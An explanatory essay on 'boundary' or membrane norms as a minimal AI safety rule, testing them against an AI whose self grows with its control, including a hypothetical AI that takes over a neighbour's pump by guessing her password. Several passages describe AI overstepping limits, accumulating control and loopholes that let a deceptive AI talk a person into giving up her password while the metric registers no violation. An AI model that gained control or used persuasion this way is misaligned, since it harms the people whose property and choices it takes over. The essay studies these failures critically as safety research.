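# Respecting others' boundaries when an AI's own boundary grows with its control

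## What does it mean to respect a boundary, and why does a growing agent make this hard?

In AI safety research, a boundary is the layer that separates the inside of a living system or agent from the rest of the world, and through which it perceives and acts. Some authors call it a membrane. A boundary norm is a rule against crossing or destroying other agents' boundaries without their agreement. Since 2022, a small group of researchers has argued that powerful AI systems should follow such a norm, as a minimum condition for people to live safely alongside them.

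One natural view is that an agent extends as far as its control. A person's hand belongs to them partly because it moves when they want it to, and by the same reasoning a robot arm or a team of subordinate programs might belong to an AI. Such an agent grows whenever it gains control of something new. This is a problem when the new thing was inside somebody else's boundary, because the AI is supposed to stay within its own boundary, which expands as it gains control.

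### Boundaries, preferences and social rules

The AI researcher Andrew Critch began a series of posts on boundaries in July 2022. His shortest definition, from *Acausal normalcy* (2023), is that a boundary is "the approximate causal separation of regions" in physical space or in an abstract space such as cyberspace. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. In each case, outside influence arrives mostly through particular channels, such as the gate in the fence or the ports that the firewall leaves open.

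The boundaries on this list differ in how permanent they are. Skin stays with a person for life, but an owner who sells a fenced yard loses the right to decide who enters it. Any account that covers both must allow a person's boundaries to change.

Critch uses "respecting a boundary" to mean approaching it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. He contrasts a rule that people should get his consent before entering his home with a rule that they should look up each season's fashions and copy them. Many people find the fashion rule shallower. Critch explains this by saying that only the home rule concerns a boundary, but he postpones arguing for that explanation, so it remains a claim about intuitions. He also proposes that Company A should not have unfettered access to Company B's bank accounts, and that if a person opens their mind to another's influence,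 the other should put in beliefs that are true and helpful.

A boundary in this sense differs from a social rule. Critch explicitly excludes the usage in which people "set boundaries" by announcing, for example, that nobody may phone after nine. Chipmonk (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, an index page for posts on the subject, makes the same distinction and gives it as a reason to prefer the word "membranes". A fence stands whether or not anyone has a rule against climbing it, and the boundary norm is like that rule, added to a boundary that already exists.

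Boundaries are harder to distinguish from preferences. Critch's stated aim is "to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences", and Chris Lakin, who posts as Chipmonk, takes up the idea in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). On Lakin's account, respecting a bacterium's boundary would probably mean not disrupting its membrane, which doesn't require working out what the bacterium wants. This approach is attractive if the alternative is to have a machine infer the wishes of eight billion people.

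But a commenter on Lakin's post raised an awkward case. Cells often let viruses in, just as they let in nutrients, and it is hard to explain why only the virus violates the boundary without referring to what the cell prefers. Critch's definition of respect similarly depends on consent, which is a fact about what the other party decides. So perhaps an observer can locate a boundary without knowing anyone's preferences, but it seems doubtful that they can always tell a permitted crossing from a forbidden one without that knowledge.

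### Why anyone proposed this for AI

The case for boundaries starts from the difficulty of the alternative. In *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), Lakin grants that the first general AI would ideally pursue what humanity would want on full reflection, but this looks very hard to specify. It might be easier to remove the risk of extinction first and finish the rest of alignment afterwards, in which case the first system needs only the part of morality that keeps people safe. That part is the "MVP" in the title, a software term for "minimum viable product", the smallest version worth releasing.

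Lakin was describing a plan that was mainly the work of David Dalrymple, known as davidad, later a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In August 2022 davidad described a "night watchman", a single AI strong enough to stop others from going to war, which would ensure a basic level of security for its citizens and do nothing else. The AI would be scored on how the worst-off citizen fared, counting both violations of that citizen's boundaries and any shortfall in basic access to natural resources. In December 2022 he conjectured that there is some set of features humans can understand such that keeping all of them near zero would make existential safety highly probable. He was optimistic largely because of work by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant on defining boundaries formally.

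Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reproduces a January 2023 comment in which davidad explains why defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings was his favourite target for an AI. He considered it "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values, and less unnatural than corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it.

Critch also argues that very different beings might agree to respect boundaries, because boundaries matter to the functioning of every living thing, and that this wide appeal would make the norm less parochial than most human morality. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* found this "somewhat plausible but far from clear" and complained that Critch had produced few compelling mathematical models to support it.

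None of these authors presents boundaries as a full solution. Lakin calls the result "bare minimum safety". A person whose membrane stays intact is safe and controls what is inside it, but may still get nothing good from the world outside. According to a 2023 exposition of davidad's plan, which Lakin quotes, the plan could cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's boundary and an AI that crossed that boundary to treat it would conflict with the norm.

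A reader of Lakin's 2024 post posed seven test cases, and davidad's answers showed how little the norm might cover. He thought that encasing a house in concrete with someone inside would probably cross that person's boundary, but that withholding a cure from a dying person definitely would not. Destroying all of a person's food sources without touching their body would "almost surely" not cross it either. He therefore thought an AI would also need a handful of positive goals, such as supplying clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere habitable. He was unsure about advertising and called the whole area of persuasion a weak point of the concept.

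Others in that discussion were harsher. One claimed that no reasonably precise definition of a membrane could be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. If the membrane is narrow, an attacker can ruin a person without piercing it. If it is wide enough to include everything the person depends on, people's membranes overlap and they pierce each other's constantly in ordinary life, so some notion of implied consent has to determine which piercings are acceptable. Another participant pointed out that the commenter had offered no proof. The dilemma is still worth taking seriously because a growing agent faces both halves of it.

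Most of this work dates from 2022 to 2024, and davidad's emphasis has since shifted. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026) describes his growing hope that some existing AI systems are already aligned enough for their further reflection to go well. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports on his newer research, which aims to cultivate wisdom and an ever-widening scope of care in AI systems. The case for a minimal norm doesn't depend on whether its best-known advocate still puts it first, but it does require that such a norm can be stated for the kind of agent that AI systems are becoming.

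### An agent that extends as far as its control

A control-defined self is an agent that includes whatever responds to its commands above some threshold. It needs a threshold because control comes in degrees, which researchers measure in several ways. The agent absorbs a resource, a tool or another agent when its control over that thing rises past the threshold. An AI that installs copies of itself on a new server has absorbed the server. An AI that directs a dozen subordinate programs has absorbed them if they reliably do what it tells them.

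Some philosophers have similarly been willing to extend the self to objects. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in the 1990s that a notebook could be part of the mind of its owner, a man named Otto who has lost much of his memory and looks things up in the notebook instead. They then asked whether an extended mind implies an extended self, and answered, "It seems so." The philosopher Brie Gertler quotes this passage but would draw the boundary of the self elsewhere. She considers whether the two sides merely use the word "mental" differently, and rejects that explanation because they disagree about which states define the self. Otto's case concerns reliance on the notebook more than control over it, so it supports the control-defined self only by analogy.

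The idea of defining a self by what it controls is already present among the people who propose boundaries. Lakin divides an agent's boundaries into things that only the agent can observe, such as its own experience, and things that only the agent can control, such as its own actions. Lakin compares these to read and write permissions on a computer. Without the part about observation and the word "only", this definition is close to a control-defined self. An AI designer could therefore adopt both respect for boundaries and a control-defined self without drawing on two opposed schools of thought.

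This kind of growth can be dangerous even when no single step looks like a violation. A commenter on Lakin's compilation imagined an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until humanity can no longer run civilisation unaided, and then stops maintaining the machines. People die, even though the AI has respected their boundaries. davidad held that withholding a cure crosses no boundary. By that reasoning, withholding maintenance would seem to cross none either, though his added goals of food and water would forbid this particular outcome. The danger came from the earlier growth of the AI's control, to which everyone may have happily agreed.

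### Bea's pump

A much smaller case is easier to reason about. An AI runs the irrigation on one farm, opening valves and starting and stopping the farm's pumps to keep the crops watered. Bea lives next door and waters her own field with a pump that she bought, keeps on her land, and turns on and off from her phone. One day the AI becomes able to operate Bea's pump too. Perhaps she gave it the password before a holiday, or perhaps it guessed the password.

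Is the pump now inside the AI, inside Bea's boundary, or both?

Suppose the pump is inside the AI's boundary. Then switching it off in a dry week is an internal matter, like a person lowering an arm, and a norm about other agents' boundaries doesn't forbid it, even if Bea's field dries out. If the pump is still inside Bea's boundary, every command the AI sends without her agreement is a crossing, and the AI has to treat the pump as outside itself even though it controls the pump as fully as its own valves. That instruction is coherent, but the AI can't tell whose pump it is by checking what responds to its commands, so it needs some other source of information.

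The answer "both" may describe the wiring most accurately. It also means that the two boundaries overlap, like the membranes Lakin's critic described, so the norm now has to govern a region that each party can call its own. Lakin's criterion of unique control gives a stranger result. Once the AI can also operate the pump, even if only by guessing Bea's password, neither has unique control of it, so by that test the pump leaves Bea's boundary without entering the AI's.

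It isn't clear whether the pump was ever inside Bea's boundary. Critch's fence suggests it was, but a pump that waters a field looks much like a food source, and davidad placed food sources outside. Lakin raised the possibility of formalising and enforcing the boundaries of physical property. That would bring the pump back inside, but it would also build some theory of property into a norm that was meant to be minimal.

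Critch's latest treatment, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), goes some way in that direction. It defines stealing as violating an agent's "resource boundaries" without permission, in a way that predictably destabilises "anticipations of control and possession". Critch means this to apply even in communal societies, which still need stable expectations about who has access to what. On this definition, an AI that guesses Bea's password and takes over her pump has stolen it, because she had good reason to expect that she alone would run it. But this verdict depends on her expectations, which can change. Critch doesn't count stable predation or parasitism as stealing, because everyone involved anticipates them. If the AI has already taken over every other pump in the valley and Bea expects to lose hers next, it is less clear what her loss destabilises.

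Anyone proposing a workable norm would have to answer three questions about the pump. Does the norm still constrain the AI once the AI controls the thing the norm protected? Must the AI measure crossings against a fixed baseline, such as the boundaries before it began to grow, and if so, which one? And which kinds of growth are legitimate, given that the AI could have got the pump by purchase, gift, persuasion or guessing a password?

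Few writers have taken up these questions together, and the combined topic has no settled name. Chipmonk's index lists about fifty posts on boundaries from 2018 to 2025, including one on measuring an agent's power to affect its surroundings and, under a separate heading, one on whether property rights explain certain asymmetries in ethics. Elsewhere, information theorists have studied how to measure control, philosophers of mind have studied where a self ends, and political philosophers have studied how a person can come to own something and what makes consent valid. They have mostly done so without considering an AI or a case like the neighbour's pump.

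## How do the formal proposals define a boundary and its violation?

To decide whether an AI crosses Bea's boundary when it switches off her pump, an observer needs a definition that covers more than skin and fences. Lakin and davidad both build on the definition in Critch (2022), *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. It applies to "living systems", a term Critch extends to humanity as a whole. A living system has a boundary that separates its inside from the rest of the world, and the inside and the boundary together make decisions that maintain this separation.

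### Critch's measure of leakage

Critch starts by modeling the entire world as a Markov chain. At each time step $t$, the world is in some state $W_t$, which includes every physical detail, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state, so someone who knew the present completely would learn nothing more about the future by studying the past.

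He then divides each state of the world into four parts:

- $V$, the viscera, is the inside of the system.
- $A$, the active boundary, consists of the boundary features that the viscera mainly control. An observer can interpret them as actions.
- $P$, the passive boundary, consists of the boundary features that the environment mainly controls. An observer can interpret them as perceptions.
- $E$, the environment, is everything else.

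Together the four parts cover the whole state without overlapping. They needn't be regions of space. For Bea, $V$ might include her thoughts, $P$ the light reaching her eyes, $A$ the movements of her fingers, and $E$ the weather and the AI next door.

Influence should reach Bea's inside by way of her perceptions. Critch calls information that gets in any other way infiltration, and measures it as

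$$\text{Infil} = \text{Agg}_t \; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1})\,;\,E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big).$$

The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ measures, in bits, how much learning $Y$ would help someone predict $X$ if they already knew $Z$. Here they already know the system's inside, actions and perceptions at time $t$, and want to predict its inside and actions one tick later. If knowing the environment would help them, some information has bypassed the system's perceptions. "Agg" is any way of combining the values from each tick into one number, such as the average or the maximum.

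Exfiltration is the reverse, the aggregate of $I((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1}); V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t)$. It measures what the outside world learns about the inside other than through the system's actions, as a mind-reader would. When both quantities are zero, the boundary is perfect. Real boundaries leak, and *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) gives the examples of viruses in the air and brain waves that spread beyond the skull. Critch therefore calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables which, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. Critch's version is "directed" because it has separate channels for perception and action.

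Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of Bea's sight and, on heads, uses a hidden device to make her finger twitch. Nothing in her mind or her perceptions predicts the twitch, but the coin predicts it perfectly, so this tick contributes one bit of infiltration. If she instead watches the coin land and decides to press a button on heads, the result is in her perceptions before she acts, so infiltration is zero.

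Taking the maximum over all ticks can give a very different result from taking the average. One twitch in a thousand ticks gives a maximum of one bit and an average of 0.001 bits. A steady leak of 0.001 bits per tick has the same average, but its maximum is only 0.001 bits. An AI that only had to keep the average low could treat the two alike, even if the single event were a gunshot.

A stranger problem is that infiltration measures variation rather than control. If the device makes Bea's finger twitch at every tick, the twitch is certain in advance, so learning about the environment can't improve anyone's prediction of it. Infiltration is then zero, although the device completely controls the finger. To avoid this result, an observer has to consider histories in which the device stays off. Critch's formula takes a probability distribution over histories as an input, but it doesn't determine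 which distribution to use.

One commenter illustrated this with Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which stable patterns glide around. If the simulated world contains only one glider, many arbitrary ways of dividing it up will show little infiltration because so little happens. The glider seems to have a boundary because it would survive a bullet. The commenter concluded that boundaries require a causal model, in which an observer can intervene and see what changes.

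Even with the right distribution, whether switching off the pump counts as infiltration depends on which of the four parts contains the pump. If it belongs to Bea's active boundary, as her fingers do, an unexpected command from the AI that switches it off is infiltration. If it belongs to the environment, one piece of the environment has acted on another, Bea finds out by seeing her dry field, and infiltration is zero. The formula can't determine which description is correct, because the division into parts is one of its inputs.

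### When a crossing isn't a violation

Critch connects infiltration to decisions by means of a decision rule, a function $r$ that takes the system's current $V$, $A$ and $P$ and returns probabilities for its next $V$ and $A$. The rule ignores the environment, whereas the true transition probabilities may depend on it. Suppose that a rule nevertheless describes the system perfectly, so that at every tick

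$$\Pr(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} \mid V_t, A_t, P_t, E_t) = r(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} \mid V_t, A_t, P_t).$$

Since $E_t$ doesn't appear on the right, it can't make any difference on the left. Infiltration is therefore zero, meaning that once an observer knows the system's inside, actions and perceptions, knowing the environment as well doesn't help predict the left side. Conversely, zero infiltration guarantees only that some rule of this form fits, and a particular rule might still describe the system badly.

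In practice every rule will be somewhat wrong. Critch suggests several measures of the error, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which captures how surprising the real outcomes would be to someone who trusted the rule. By a standard identity in information theory, the infiltration at each tick equals the smallest average divergence that any such rule can achieve. Infiltration is therefore the part of the system's behaviour that nobody can explain from the system's own state and perceptions. The error doesn't measure how well the system decides, so a man who predictably gambles away his savings may still have an intact boundary.

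Critch uses the decision rule to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. He imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, which open their membranes to exchange DNA. The DNA crosses Bailey's boundary, but if Alex's actions leave Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up, Alex hasn't violated the boundary.

Lakin's summary of the formalism loses this distinction because it defines a violation as infiltration. Treating the arriving DNA as a kind of perception could restore it, but the definition would then depend heavily on what an observer decides to call a perception. davidad hopes that Critch will work out "boundary protocols", which would permit a surgeon to operate on a consenting patient. But in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, davidad says he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

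Decision rules may also help distinguish viruses from nutrients, even though the cell's own rule admits both. The rule still describes what the cell does after a nutrient enters, but it soon stops doing so after a virus takes over the cell's machinery. An observer could use this difference without considering what the cell prefers. However, a sufficiently complicated rule could describe infected cells as accurately as healthy ones, and an observer using that rule would see no violation. Critch leaves the choice of rules open, so the observer still has to decide which rule counts as the cell's own.

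### A system that maintains its boundary at any size

The last part of Critch's definition is self-referential. The system's decisions must perpetuate the properties that make it a living system, including the property of making such decisions. Critch justifies this requirement by selection. Systems that preserve themselves last longer, so more of them are around to be noticed.

The definition does not limit how large the system may become. A system that is repeatedly disturbed by an unpredictable neighbour could strengthen its boundary or take the neighbour inside. Once the neighbour is inside, the disturbance is one part of the viscera influencing another, so it no longer adds to infiltration. If the system absorbed the entire world, infiltration would be trivially zero because there would be no environment left to leak in. Critch requires a living system to be only a part of the world,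 which rules out absorbing everything but does not rule out any smaller expansion.

The closest he comes to a limit is a condition on the environment. A "situation rule" predicts the next perceptions and environment from the current actions, perceptions and environment, and the system survives only if its surroundings stay hospitable enough for the rule to keep working roughly as before. A system therefore endangers itself if it wrecks its niche, but it can grow without that danger, whatever it absorbs, as long as it keeps the niche in good order.

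In functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a function that other systems may also be running. Critch observes that such an agent draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the function and considers all of them to be itself. He thinks the theory moves the problem of drawing boundaries from physical space into a space of algorithms, where it remains unsolved.

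### davidad's prediction-error test

In his replies to Lakin's 2024 post on safety, davidad also uses prediction error, but he asks what caused it. He treats a boundary as a way of dividing up a causal model, a simplified description of the physical world. An action pierces the boundary if it makes that model predict worse than it would have otherwise, relative to the best model that divides the world in the same way but lets influences cross the boundary freely. So an AI pierces Bea's boundary if it does something to her after which nobody can predict her well without allowing for a direct influence from outside.

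Speech that distracts someone probably doesn't pierce the boundary under this test, because it arrives through the person's hearing, which the model already includes. A sound would pierce the boundary only if it caused damage that an observer couldn't sensibly describe as a change of mind, or if it lay far outside the conditions under which the model works. Giving someone free food probably doesn't pierce it either, as long as they have the usual control over whether to accept.

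davidad's reason for clearing the AI that withholds a cure is that failing to help has no counterfactual impact. In other words, he compares what the AI does with what would have happened had it done nothing. A commenter asked whether he would say the same if the disease was itself about to breach the patient's boundary and the cure would have prevented this. The test as he states it gives the same answer, because the AI didn't cause the disease.

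Davidad treats advertising as two cases. Offering someone a bad trade because they have just seen another company's advertisement definitely doesn't pierce their boundary, since the AI has only exploited a tendency that was already there. Showing them the advertisement might pierce it, depending on how the advertisement works. If it works in the ways that people typically influence one another, the model already covers it. If it is a more powerful stimulus than anything people have met before, it would pierce the boundary. But davidad admits that the familiar techniques are "already pretty bad", which is why he called advertising a weak point.

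As one remedy, he considers forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Less capable AIs would inspect each proposed action and reject any they could interpret as a meaningful message. Another commenter replied that this was probably not an option, because countries and advertisers already use such systems to compete.

Critch's formula has the same weakness as davidad's version. A lie reaches Bea through her ears, so it belongs to $P$ and adds nothing to infiltration. An AI could talk her into revealing her password and still get a perfect score. A commenter on Lakin's summary made the point more generally, saying that knowing an attacker can reach someone only through the expected channels "doesn't help very much". Some harms also need no channel to the victim. One critic imagined an enemy who creates minds that a man named Steve would care about and hurts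 them without ever telling him, which changes nothing inside Steve's boundary.

A low score is therefore compatible with serious harm. A high score can also mean very different things, and Lakin distinguishes violations, which leave the boundary in place, from dissolutions, which end it. Injecting harmless saline into someone's arm against their will is a violation, while injecting a deadly poison is a dissolution. Likewise, stealing an object from a house or slipping across a closed border is a violation, while burning the house down or overthrowing the government is a dissolution. Lakin considers it more important to prevent dissolution, because a person whose boundary survives can still exercise control over it.

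In Critch's terms, a violation might be a burst of infiltration after which the old decision rule works again, while after a dissolution it never does. One of Lakin's readers showed that this test doesn't clearly separate the two. People who must submit to several saline injections a day, or whose possessions disappear so often that they can't accumulate any, have suffered only a series of violations, yet they may have little left to control. An AI that took over a person's tools one at a time could raise the same difficulty.

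### Can a Markov blanket follow something that moves?

The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that Markov blankets are the wrong mathematical object for an agent's boundary because they can't move with the agent. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary by Lakin, gives his example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. The model has a variable for the physical contents of each small region of space at each moment, and a Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. If the blanket encloses both possible paths, it also encloses some empty air. If it encloses only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be, it leaves out the grasshopper after the hop.

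Waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model's probabilities before anyone learns the outcome. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), Demski, who credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat, considers a different model with a single variable for the agent at each moment, wherever the agent is. A blanket would then work, but whoever built the model must already have found the agent, which is what the blanket was meant to do.

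John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. He argued that a blanket can be any quantity that leaves the inside and outside independent once an observer knows it, not just a set of variables from the original model. Such a quantity can be defined for a moving boundary. For example, the temperature at the surface of a grasshopper's body has a definite value even though the surface keeps moving. Demski accepted that his argument had made an unnecessary assumption and added a note saying so.

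He also pointed out that, under the more general notion, the blanket may lose its causal properties if it has no particular relation to the underlying causal model, and Critch needs those properties to call some features inputs and others outputs. Wentworth still thought that agent boundaries were basically Markov blankets, but conceded that the simplest version is missing something about where the agent is.

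A different commenter observed that Critch's boundary is a function of the whole state of the world, not a fixed set of variables, so it can pick out different matter at different times. This seems correct, and it means the formalism still works when an agent grows. One function might select whatever currently responds to Bea's decisions, and another might select whatever currently responds to the AI's. If both select the pump, though, both functions are mathematically valid, and the formalism contains no reason to protect one selection over the other.

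Garrabrant raised a related problem in comments on Critch's post. He doubted that a boundary divides neatly into an active part and a passive part. He would define the active part as the smallest part of the boundary containing all the information that flows out of the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest containing all the information that flows in from the environment, and let the two overlap. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, as measured by the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit among contributors. Garrabrant found this interesting but too approximate, since some features seem to be controlled by both sides, or neither. Bea's pump is such a feature once the AI has the password. Critch's method would still assign it to one side, and a small shift in who uses it more could change the assignment.

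Garrabrant also objected to treating a boundary as persisting along a single line of time. Whether the formula registers infiltration can depend on how long each tick of the clock lasts. Suppose each tick lasts a day. On Monday evening the AI plans to text Bea, on Tuesday morning it does so, and on Tuesday afternoon she turns off her pump because of the text. The AI's plan on Monday helps to predict her action on Tuesday, but her perceptions on Monday don't include the plan. The formula therefore registers infiltration, even though she read the message before acting. With one-second ticks, it would not.

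Critch left the length of each time step for later work and didn't think it crucial. In his dialogue with Lakin, davidad calls a single clock for the whole world "clearly inadequate" and prefers to record only which events can influence which others. He thinks Garrabrant's approach to time is better still, but defining boundaries within it would be even harder.

Boundaries also begin and end, which makes them harder to define. One reader of Critch's post asked how to describe a baby that grows inside its mother and gradually establishes its own boundaries, or a person who slowly loses agency while dying. This reader preferred to ask which boundaries work well for a given situation and goal, rather than start from fixed boundaries. That question is reasonable to ask about a baby, but it is more worrying for an AI to ask it about Bea if the AI's own goals help determine the answer.

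### Attempts to find boundaries in data

Critch hoped that different observers could agree on where boundaries lie, because the definition uses only general concepts such as mutual information and causation.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and that important quantities, such as which policy is best for the agent, can change with the boundary chosen. This is a reason to doubt agreement about where a boundary lies. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of what acts and observes or just another object, depending on the activity. Their argument is philosophical, with a formal proof left to future work. Still, the stick is a simpler version of the pump, and it is hard to see how a purely statistical definition would avoid the ambiguity.

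Some of the confusion may come from using Markov blankets for more than they were designed to do. They began as a tool for identifying which variables matter to an inference, and later became central to the free energy principle. This theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, models things that persist as though they minimise surprise. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that writers in that tradition confuse the statistical tool with a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. Critch rejects the assumption that living systems minimise surprise, but he too needs a reason to treat one statistical division as the real one.

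Researchers sympathetic to the free energy principle have begun to supply such reasons. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) describe an algorithm that labels each small element of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment, and lets the labels change over time. An element must be part of the boundary before it can pass from the environment to the inside. The algorithm can therefore track a flame as it travels down a fuse, even though the flame consists of different material at each moment.

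Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that blankets alone don't identify objects, because far too many sets of elements have one. They therefore prefer whichever labelling gives the simplest description of the whole system, though this doesn't always leave a single option. When they tested the algorithm on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging balls that knock together, it commonly found two different solutions, both sensible. In one, the moving balls were the object and the nearly stationary balls were the environment. In the other, the stationary balls were the boundary between the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead claim only that their labels are useful for prediction, not that they have deeper metaphysical significance, yet such labels might determine whom an AI may interfere with.

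Other proposals change what counts as a good boundary. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no blanket with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space, which measures how independent the inside and outside are there. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026), a speculative paper that also tries to derive gravity from limits on information processing, starts from two independence conditions much like zero infiltration and zero exfiltration. It then identifies the agent with the smallest boundary that maximises its efficiency, roughly the useful work it gets from each unit of information it irreversibly processes. Unlike Critch's definition, this gives a rule about size, but the rule favours a small boundary only among those that are equally efficient. If including Bea's pump made the AI more efficient, the pump would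 fall inside the AI's boundary, regardless of who paid for it.

Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) is the most direct attempt to locate agents without labelling them in advance. Zarncke's program takes unlabelled measurements over time, discards the variables that hardly change, and groups the rest by how much information they share. It then tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak, $\varepsilon$. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states. For agents that move, Zarncke suggests looking for quantities that stay the same under movement, much as Wentworth did, but these are still hard to find.

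So far Zarncke has run the program on simulations of very simple agents, and says it can't yet discover agents in real-world data. It grouped several solar panels into one agent when they responded identically to the sun, even though they stood apart and didn't communicate. A more serious mistake for the boundary norm was that it merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted quickly, because they were no longer independent enough to pass the test separately. If Bea and the AI both ran her pump and reacted to each other's use of it, a program like this might well report a single agent, with no boundary between them for the AI to respect.

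## How can control define where an agent ends?

A definition based on control may avoid the mistake of Zarncke's program, which merged agents that reacted to each other quickly. This definition starts from one agent's commands and counts whatever responds to them as part of that agent, so Bea and the AI have separate selves even if both include the pump. Roboticists have worked out this idea in the most detail, because a robot can't use its arm well without some way to tell the arm from the rest of the scene.

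### A body made of whatever moves on command

Yang, Jayaraman and colleagues (2019) give an especially clear definition in *Morphology-Agnostic Visual Robotic Control*. Their system, MAVRIC, controls a robot using camera images of it and needs no prior description of the robot's shape. They compare the problem to the one a child faces at an arcade claw machine, moving the joystick for a few seconds to find out how the claw responds.

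The camera tracks many points in the scene, some on the robot and some not. While the robot carries out random commands, MAVRIC gives each point $P_i$ a score for responsiveness,

$$R_i = I(\Delta S_i\,;A),$$

where $A$ is the command and $\Delta S_i$ is the change in the point's position that follows it. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing the command helps to predict the movement. The body is the set of points that score above some threshold $\delta$:

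$$B_\delta = \{P_i : R_i > \delta\}.$$

Suppose each command to a robot is either left or right, with equal probability. A hammer head that always moves as commanded scores one bit, the highest possible score. The end of a loose rope that swings the commanded way three times out of four scores only 0.19 bits, and a bolt in the wall scores zero because it never moves. A threshold of 0.5 bits includes the hammer in the robot's body but not the rope, while a threshold of 0.1 bits includes both. Yang and colleagues draw the same contrast without numbers. The most responsive point may be on a firmly held hammer, but if a loose rope replaces the hammer, that point will be back in the gripper.

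MAVRIC was tested on a cheap, imprecise robot arm, which made 100 small random movements in about 20 seconds. Its gripper was empty or held pliers, a wrench, a marker or a pencil. Most versions of the program almost always found the tool, or the last link of the arm if the gripper was empty, with an average error of about 2 cm. When a second arm made the same kind of random movements beside the first, MAVRIC still found the arm whose commands it was receiving.

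As Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold to include more of the arm, points that weren't on the robot soon qualified too, so they added a filter to discard points that had barely moved.

By this definition, a robot's body grows when its gripper closes on a tool and shrinks when it lets go. It also shrinks if the robot's last link breaks and moves at random. The definition doesn't require physical contact, so a pump that responds to an AI's commands over a network could be as much a part of the AI's body as a hammer is of the robot's.

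A point can be fully responsive without obeying. If it always moves left when commanded to move right, it still scores a full bit, because the command predicts the movement perfectly. A neighbour who reliably did the opposite of what the AI advised would therefore be as much a part of the AI as one who always complied.

It also matters that the commands are random. Suppose the AI runs the farm's pumps on dry days, and Bea independently runs hers on dry days too. The AI's commands would help predict what her pump does, even though the AI doesn't control it. Random commands remove this correlation because they don't depend on the weather. But to test Bea's pump this way, the AI would have to switch it on and off at random, which crosses her boundary if the pump is inside it. The AI could check its permissions instead, but it would then be relying on a causal model of the pump rather than an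 experiment.

### What newer robots have learned about their bodies

Newer systems learn much more than which points belong to the body. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes Neural Jacobian Fields, a method published in 2025 that uses cameras and random movements to learn a robot's three-dimensional shape and how each point on it will respond to the motors. The method worked on a soft hand with no internal sensors. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) recovered the positions of a real arm's joint axes. Their predictions of where its tip would be had a median error of 6.4 mm, while the standard model was off by 11.7 mm even after calibration. *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* (2023) reports that a learned self-model can also help a robot detect damage and recover from it.

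These successes don't show that control is the right definition of a self, because the experimenters judged them against their own idea of the robot's body. Yang and colleagues, for example, had already decided that a pencil in the gripper counted as part of the arm.

In *DIJE* (Toshimitsu, Kawaharazuka and colleagues, 2025), a program labels parts of a camera image as belonging to a robot if their motion is consistently related to the robot's joints, with a cut-off of 0.2 that the researchers set by hand. The robot used the same estimates to learn to steer the tip of a rake and the head of a vacuum cleaner. Counterintuitively, the program didn't label the robot's own shoulder as part of the robot, because the shoulder wasn't moving.

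The shoulder could have moved, so a definition of the self has to specify whether it counts the control an agent is using or all the control available to it. An AI that knows Bea's password but has never used it could take complete control of her pump, though it currently exercises none. Available control seems more relevant to safety, because otherwise a dangerous agent could keep its self small by waiting to use the control it has.

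Some robots recognise themselves without using commands. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, had a humanoid pick out its own body in images that also showed either a person or, in simulation, an identical robot. It was right more than 99.5% of the time. The robot compares what the camera shows with the joint angles it senses, although *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes the cue for this kind of recognition as movement in response to the robot's commands. If somebody lifted the robot's arm, the arm would still count as its own. An AI that used a similar test and had read-only access to the sensors on Bea's pump might count the pump as part of itself, even though it couldn't turn the pump on.

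Mislabeling "self" and "other" can distort a robot's model of its own shape. Chen and colleagues tested this by deliberately swapping some of the labels before training the model. A few wrong labels added a ghostly patch where the other body stood. With half of the labels wrong, the overlap between the model and the robot's real body fell from 0.90 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Absolute control, and control that an agent only attempts

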